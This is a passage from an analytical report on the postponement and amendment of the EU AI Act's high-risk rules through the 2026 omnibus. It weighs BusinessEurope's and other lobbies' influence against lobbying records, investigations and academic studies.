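The legislators justified the delay by noting that standards, guidance and national supervisory authorities were all behind schedule. Recital 40 of the omnibus states that keeping the August 2026 date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". Without a harmonised standard, a company has to pay for its own interpretation of the requirements, and may have to pay again if the standard differs from that interpretation.

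The Commission's guidelines were also late. The draft of May 2026 would have left companies about eleven weeks before the original deadline. BusinessEurope had complained in July 2025 that six months was too short, and the delay supported its case.

The counterargument is that the delay withheld protection from people the Act was meant to cover. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the affected uses. A job applicant rejected by a ranking tool in early 2027 cannot rely on the Act's requirements for data quality or human oversight. EU data protection and discrimination law still applies, but legislators adopted the AI Act because they considered existing law insufficient.

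Standards are also voluntary. The duties are in the Act itself, and some need no technical specification, such as the employer's duty to tell workers before using a high-risk system. Yet legislators postponed the whole part of the Act that contains this duty and the fundamental rights impact assessment. They could have delayed only the requirements that depend on standards and let the rest begin in August 2026.

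Late standards were a good reason for some delay and would probably have led to a postponement even without BusinessEurope. But they do not explain why the delay covered every high-risk duty, or fully explain its length, since the final dates no longer depend on when the standards are ready. Fixing the dates did have one advantage for the people the Act protects, because companies help draft the standards, and under the Commission's proposal slow drafting could have postponed the companies' own duties, up to the latest possible date.

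### BusinessEurope's narrower requests

The closest match between a BusinessEurope demand and the omnibus concerns Article 72, an obscure provision that requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. The 2024 Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan. In July 2025 BusinessEurope objected that a template would limit providers' flexibility, and it wanted companies to write plans "that fit their organizational structure and technologies".

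The omnibus removes the Commission's power to impose a template and replaces it with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. According to recital 41, the change offers "more flexibility" for providers to set up monitoring "tailored to their organisation". The reasoning and some of the vocabulary match BusinessEurope's July paper, which came four months before the Commission's proposal. This match is better evidence of influence than a shared wish for delay, though another association may have made the same point in similar words.

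The January 2025 request on radio equipment had a more mixed result. High-risk status depends on a third-party safety assessment, which EU product laws sometimes let manufacturers avoid by following harmonised standards. BusinessEurope argued that products that avoid the assessment this way should not be classed as high-risk, but the Commission disagreed.

The omnibus gives manufacturers part of what they wanted. It excludes products from the high-risk category if they need a third-party assessment solely because of risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference. It also confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself require a third-party assessment. But a manufacturer that follows standards can still have a high-risk system, and it may avoid third-party assessment only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements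 for such systems.

Legislators did not adopt some of BusinessEurope's requests. It had asked for a common list of critical infrastructure, which the omnibus does not contain, although the postponement gives energy companies 16 more months to prepare. It had also asked that companies be allowed to replace the paper declaration of conformity with a digital product passport, an electronic record of a product's details, but legislators did not change the article on that declaration.

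BusinessEurope wanted a single risk assessment of workplace algorithms to satisfy the AI Act, data protection law and the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps. The omnibus only lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment in the fundamental rights impact assessment, which most private employers do not have to carry out.

### Machinery and other product laws

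The omnibus goes further on the overlap with product law, which BusinessEurope had complained about since 2021. It moves machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A. For products covered by the laws in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the EU writes corresponding requirements into the product laws.

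Machine makers will therefore deal mainly with one law, the Machinery Regulation. However, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that law, and these must reflect the AI Act's rules and apply by 2 August 2028. Bitkom had asked for all the Section A laws to be treated this way, but legislators agreed to it only for machinery.

For the other products in Section A, such as medical devices, a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. This is the closest legislators have come to BusinessEurope's 2021 demand that high-risk rules apply only where there is a "regulatory gap". Its value to companies depends on which duties the Commission limits, and the limits must not reduce the overall level of protection.

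Legislators also narrowed the definition of "safety component". AI that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift would probably fall outside the definition, but software that controls the lift's brakes would not.

### Changes beyond BusinessEurope's list

Several amendments, including the change to the AI literacy duty, helped companies although BusinessEurope had not requested them in its January or July 2025 papers. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that knowledge, and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. This makes the duty easier for employers to meet and harder to enforce.

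The amendments also lightened registration. A provider that uses the Article 6(3) filter to treat its system as not high-risk must still enter the system in the EU database, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, but journalists, unions and rejected applicants lose a public explanation. This weakens the registration duty, one of the safeguards negotiators added in 2023 in response to criticism of self-assessment.

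The Commission had proposed to end the AI literacy duty for companies and to abolish registration for systems filtered out of the high-risk category, but Parliament and the Council kept both duties in weaker form.

The omnibus lets small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simplified form of quality management that the 2024 Act reserved for microenterprises. It also extends some relief that smaller firms already had, such as simplified technical documentation, to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Their fines are capped at a lower level too. BusinessEurope supports cutting regulatory burdens for small firms by 35%, but it did not single them out in its requests on the AI Act.

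Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they apply a list of safeguards. This permission, which the Act previously gave only to providers, affects employers that want to check their tools for discrimination. In the Omnibook, BusinessEurope had asked in general terms for data protection law to allow more use of sensitive data in AI.

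The omnibus also added a ban to the Act. From 2 December 2026 it prohibits "nudifier" systems, which produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company that sells a general image generator also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material and the company has no reasonable safeguards. BusinessEurope did not raise the subject in its papers, and the ban is a new burden on some of the firms it represents.

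### The draft guidelines and employers

The draft classification guidelines of May 2026 could affect employers as much as the new dates do. DLA Piper interprets them to mean that the vendor of a general AI assistant avoids high-risk status only if all its documentation excludes high-risk uses. If that is correct, many vendors will have a reason to exclude recruitment in their documentation.

If an employer buys such an assistant and uses it to rank job applicants anyway, the employer changes the system's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the Act. It then has to meet the full requirements on documentation, risk management and testing, instead of the shorter list of duties for deployers.

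The omnibus spells out what the original vendor must normally give to a company in this position: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But a vendor that has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one does not have to provide any of this. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them. Vendors and employers both belong to BusinessEurope's member federations, but their interests conflict on this question.

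## What lobbying records, investigations and academic studies show

Campaign groups and academics have tried to explain why legislators changed the AI Act as they did, mostly by studying large technology companies or treating business as a single group. They list BusinessEurope in a ranking or quote it briefly, if they mention it at all, so its own role must largely be inferred.

### Money and meetings

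BusinessEurope declared lobbying costs of €6.0 to €6.5 million for 2023 and the equivalent of 31 full-time lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE*, which republishes entries from the EU's Transparency Register. That budget covers every subject it works on. The digital industry spent about €113 million on EU lobbying in the same year, by the count in Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026). (LobbyControl is a German group that campaigns for limits on lobbying.)

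However, spending is a poor guide to access. A Euronews article, *Big tech, banking, energy* (2025), reports that BusinessEurope had 467 declared meetings with EU officials between 2014 and early 2025, more than any other organisation. Google came second with 381. The European Round Table for Industry had more than 150 high-level Commission meetings in ten years on a declared budget of under €500,000 a year. Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) calls that budget unrealistically low. Organisations report their own figures to the register, which Corporate Europe Observatory describes as "ultimately voluntary".

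The Euronews article also reports 295 European Parliament passes for BusinessEurope, while LobbyFacts lists 18 accredited lobbyists in December 2024. The larger number is probably the total of passes issued over many years.

Some of BusinessEurope's lead in meetings probably comes from its role as a social partner. Transparency International EU's *Who has been lobbying the European Commission* counted 129 high-level meetings for BusinessEurope under the Commission that took office in December 2019, and a European trade union body came second. A high total is therefore weak evidence of lobbying on AI. The records from the years when the Act was drafted also cover only senior officials. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission's disclosure rules applied to about 400 senior officials until January 2025 and now apply to around 1,500.

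*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a Corporate Europe Observatory report, counted 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists in the European Parliament's records up to mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of the meetings, and civil society groups for 13%. Google had the most (28), followed by the consumer organisation BEUC (18), Microsoft (14) and Siemens (12). BusinessEurope is not in the top ten, so it had at most nine meetings.

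But five of the top ten (Google, Microsoft, Siemens, Meta and Bosch) were on BusinessEurope's 2020 list of partner companies. Together they had 73 meetings, which the records list only under the companies' names.

The count is incomplete. Only the lead negotiators for each political group had to report meetings, and some did so only after Schyns's team contacted them. Members' assistants did not have to report theirs. One assistant told the investigators that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants and advisers, because they "do the drafting". The count also includes meetings about AI in general, not just the Act.

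*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Peking University, reports 287 meetings on the Act in 2023, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had the most.

### Why the Council is harder to see

The national federations' contacts with their own governments are the least documented. Schyns explains that Council diplomats do not have to declare meetings with lobbyists, and that many member states have no register that would make such meetings traceable. An EU official said the matter fell within "the hard core" of national sovereignty. France and the Czech Republic, which chaired the Council during much of its work on the Act, did not answer Schyns's request for comment.

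Schyns obtained Council minutes through Sweden's representation in Brussels. The minutes show that governments disagreed in May 2022 about whether the Act should cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) at all, but they do not show who had lobbied those governments.

Most of the surviving evidence is material that lobbyists chose to publish. According to Wang, the Czech industry confederation published an open letter in November 2022 in which 23 companies and research bodies, including Microsoft, asked the Czech presidency to drop the separate chapter on general-purpose AI. In March 2023 Lewiatan, BusinessEurope's Polish member, argued that responsibility should lie mainly with companies that apply AI rather than those that develop it. These documents show that national federations were active on the issue, but not what any minister did as a result.

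### The 2023 investigation

Schyns relied on documents obtained through freedom of information requests and on interviews with about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts. Schyns argues that American technology companies weakened the Act, especially on GPAI. When the French presidency proposed rules for GPAI in 2022, Google complained to the Commission that the text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers". BSA, a software lobby created by Microsoft, organised a joint letter against the rules. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance said that large technology companies had asked some small firms in the Alliance's network to sign, and that the Alliance had advised them not to.

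The Council then postponed the detailed GPAI rules, which Schyns counts as a success for these companies. Schyns mentions BusinessEurope in one sentence, as one of the "influential business associations" that wanted GPAI left out, and quotes its statement of 30 November 2022. According to Wang, however, a Council draft from late September already included the postponement. BusinessEurope may have lobbied privately before then, but its statement came too late to cause the change.

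The United States government had also sent the Czech presidency a paper that autumn objecting to the broad definition of AI, the unclear criteria for high-risk uses and the burden on GPAI providers. BusinessEurope's statement covered the same three subjects. The US government, Google and European employers had all asked for a narrower definition before the Council adopted one, and Schyns's documents do not show how much influence each had.

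The report is more reliable on what companies asked for than on what they achieved. Schyns thought it "highly unlikely" that the trilogues would produce strict obligations for general-purpose AI models, but the adopted Act has a chapter of binding rules for these models.

### Matching the omnibus to lobby papers

The January 2026 analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl sets passages from the Commission's November 2025 proposals on AI and data protection beside quotations from lobby papers. It does not name BusinessEurope.

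Some of the Commission's proposed changes closely match what industry associations requested. DOT Europe had asked that providers who can justify using the Article 6(3) filter not have to register their systems, and the Commission proposed deleting that duty. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after the relevant standards were published, and CCIA Europe made a similar request. The Commission proposed a delay with a similar structure, but with a gap of only six months for Annex III uses. BusinessEurope had asked for a flat extension of at least 24 months, so if lobbying influenced the design of the delay, the technology associations' idea had more influence than BusinessEurope's.

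Other matches are looser. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their personal data if answering took "disproportionate effort". The Commission proposed to let them refuse requests that abuse the right of access. Companies could therefore refuse some large but honest requests under Google's proposal but not under the Commission's. The German government had also asked for limits on this right, as the analysis acknowledges.

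More importantly, the analysis quotes demands that resemble the proposal but does not count those that failed. Meta, for example, wanted implementation and enforcement of the whole Act paused, which did not happen. Without a count of the failures, nobody can tell whether technology companies did better than other lobbies. Who gets the credit also depends on whose papers are examined. BusinessEurope's request to drop the binding template for monitoring plans matches the omnibus at least as well as several of the examples, so applying the same method to its papers would make BusinessEurope look influential too.

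BusinessEurope's director general, Markus Beyrer, had already offered a different interpretation on the day of the proposal, calling the wider digital package a matter of "democratic responsiveness". Both sides accept that the Commission gave business much of what it wanted, but they disagree about whether this was legitimate. That depends partly on who else the Commission heard. In 2025, 40% of meetings with commissioners' personal staff were with companies and 29% with business associations, according to figures quoted in LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026). Newswav's *Who has the Commission had meetings with* puts NGOs' share at about 16% in an early count of the new Commission's meetings.

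This imbalance is evidence against Beyrer's use of the word "democratic", although it does not show that any particular meeting changed the text. Elected legislators and national governments later approved the delay, which supports Beyrer's view. They also refused to abolish the registration duty, which suggests that they did not simply adopt industry's requests.

### What organisations wanted in 2020, and what survived

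The Commission's 2020 public consultation, held before there was a draft of the AI Act, drew 1,216 contributions, 505 of them from identifiable organisations based in the EU. About 40% of these organisations were companies or business associations. Respondents rated the importance of six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, on a scale from 1 to 5. Businesses gave an average rating of about 4.2, and NGOs about 4.7.

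Businesses therefore wanted lighter rules than NGOs did, but they did not oppose having rules. Technology firms and other businesses gave statistically indistinguishable answers on this scale, which is one reason it is hard to separate BusinessEurope's influence from theirs. The gap between business and other groups was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. The figures measure preferences, not influence, and respondents who agreed that human oversight was "very important" could still disagree about what a company should have to do.

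Two master's theses, which deserve less weight than peer-reviewed work, compare the consultation with the texts that followed. *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr 2022, Lund University) used computer-assisted text analysis to study how interest groups shaped the Act through the consultation. It found that civil society groups formed the smaller coalition but did better than expected. The thesis dates from mid-2022, so it cannot cover the Council's position, Parliament's amendments or the trilogues. Similar language also does not prove that the Commission took an idea from a submission, since the Commission's own consultation paper had set the terms of the discussion.

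*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a Leiden University thesis, compares consultation responses with the Act adopted in 2024. Ideas about oversight and administrative responsibility survived more visibly than broad ethical or strategic claims. Lake attributes this to "institutional filtering", meaning that officials can turn some requests into enforceable rules but can do little with others. The thesis does not claim to measure influence, but its explanation would fit BusinessEurope's record on points such as the monitoring template, where the group asked for a specific, easily drafted change. Such a request may succeed because it is convenient for the drafters, regardless of who sends it.

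*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto 2025), an article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, uses process tracing to follow the protection of fundamental rights through the drafts. Palmiotto finds that Parliament raised the level of protection in the trilogues, while the Council prevailed on policing and migration, and attributes these outcomes to what each institution wanted rather than to lobbying. Governments also had strong interests of their own in policing and migration, so employers did not always gain when rights groups lost.

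### Three governments and two start-ups

The best-documented case of companies influencing governments on the Act concerns general-purpose AI (GPAI), and BusinessEurope was not central to it. Wang uses successive drafts, company papers, meeting records and press reports to trace how the duties Parliament proposed for "foundation models" in June 2023 shrank over the next six months.

Two European developers became prominent in that period. Mistral AI, a French start-up founded that April, met the head of the Commission's digital department in July and members of Parliament in October. Its public affairs chief and shareholder, Cédric O, had supported stronger regulation of AI as French minister for digital affairs, but now warned that the Act could "kill" the company. Germany's Aleph Alpha met members of the federal government at least 12 times between June and November, including Chancellor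 Olaf Scholz once. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet meeting in August.

On 9 November France, Germany and Italy told a Council working party that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper ten days later, they proposed codes of conduct instead. They had considerable leverage, because Spain's presidency of the Council was about to end and Parliament faced elections in June 2024. If the talks had failed in December, the whole Act might have been delayed for a long time.

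The Commission responded on 20 November with a compromise that reserved the heavier duties for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The final deal lowered the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>. The table compares the main positions with the result.

| Who | Position in 2023 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament (June) | Risk duties for all foundation models | Only for the most capable models |
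| Microsoft (October) | Heavier duties only above a computing threshold | Met |
| Microsoft (October) | No published summary of copyrighted training data | Refused |
| France, Germany and Italy (November) | Codes of conduct, no binding rules | Refused, though a code of practice can help providers show compliance |
| Mistral AI (November) | No duty to disclose training data | Refused: providers must publish a summary |
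| BusinessEurope (November) | No separate "systemic risk" category | Refused |

Wang credits the smaller European firms with the change. American companies lobbied intensively in early 2023, and lobbyists had 67 recorded meetings on the Act with members of Parliament in March alone, but Parliament still tightened its text. Concessions came only after Mistral and Aleph Alpha became active. Wang thinks the smaller firms succeeded because they had better access to their own governments. Their message does not explain the difference, because large and small firms both argued that strict rules would harm European competitiveness. Wang also considers whether officials found European firms more credible, but the evidence for this is indirect.

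Corporate Europe Observatory published a rival account, *Trojan horses*, in March 2024, which Wang cites. According to its subtitle, European start-ups "teamed up with Big Tech" to weaken the Act. Wang's material partly supports this. Microsoft had recommended a computing threshold in October, and the final law is closer to that proposal than to the three governments' paper. Wang also writes that the start-ups and the large companies pressed governments at the same time.

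Both accounts are open to doubt. Paris and Berlin had reasons to protect national AI firms whether or not those firms asked. Lowering the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> brought more models under the heavier duties, yet Wang treats the final threshold as a further concession to industry. Wang also admits that missing documents leave weak links in the thesis's causal chain. Neither account explains why there were binding rules to weaken. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* attributes them to the arrival of ChatGPT and the "enormous time pressure" that followed.

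There is little evidence that BusinessEurope contributed to the three governments' position. Its paper opposing a systemic-risk category appeared on 29 November, ten days after theirs. Italy's government signed the joint paper although Confindustria's members were divided. The German federation BDI opposed broad duties for model developers and may have lobbied the German government against them, but Wang documents meetings with Aleph Alpha, not with the BDI.

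### Does business usually lose in Brussels?

Research on EU lobbying in general gives some idea of what to expect. Dür and colleagues studied the success of 1,043 lobbyists on 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 and found that business did worse than citizen groups, such as environmental and human rights organisations. Citizen groups won in 65% of cases and lost in 12%, while business won in 39% and lost in 44%.

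Their explanation is that most proposals added rules to a lightly regulated market. Business defended the status quo, while citizen groups usually had the support of the Commission and Parliament. Nearly all the proposals became law, so business mostly tried to limit its losses.

The AI Act partly fits this pattern. The EU had no general AI law when the Commission proposed one in 2021, and Parliament wanted to strengthen the proposal. By this measure, adopting almost any serious law would count as a success for rights groups, but they did not see the Act that way. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) applied a different standard and sharply criticised the final text.

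Business's answers to the 2020 consultation also show that it was less opposed to regulation than the explanation assumes. If it wanted a light law rather than none, the Act's adoption was not simply a defeat, and the details of the law matter more than its overall direction.

The same reasoning leads to the opposite expectation for the omnibus. The starting point was now the 2024 Act, and the Commission proposed to loosen it. This gave business an ally it usually lacks, while citizen groups had to defend the existing rules. The 2008–2010 result is therefore a poor baseline for 2025 and 2026, although the explanation for it still applies.

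Even with the Commission as an ally, BusinessEurope did not win on every point. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that one round of negotiations on the omnibus collapsed, mainly over the rules for machinery and medical devices. In the end, only machinery got a broad exemption.
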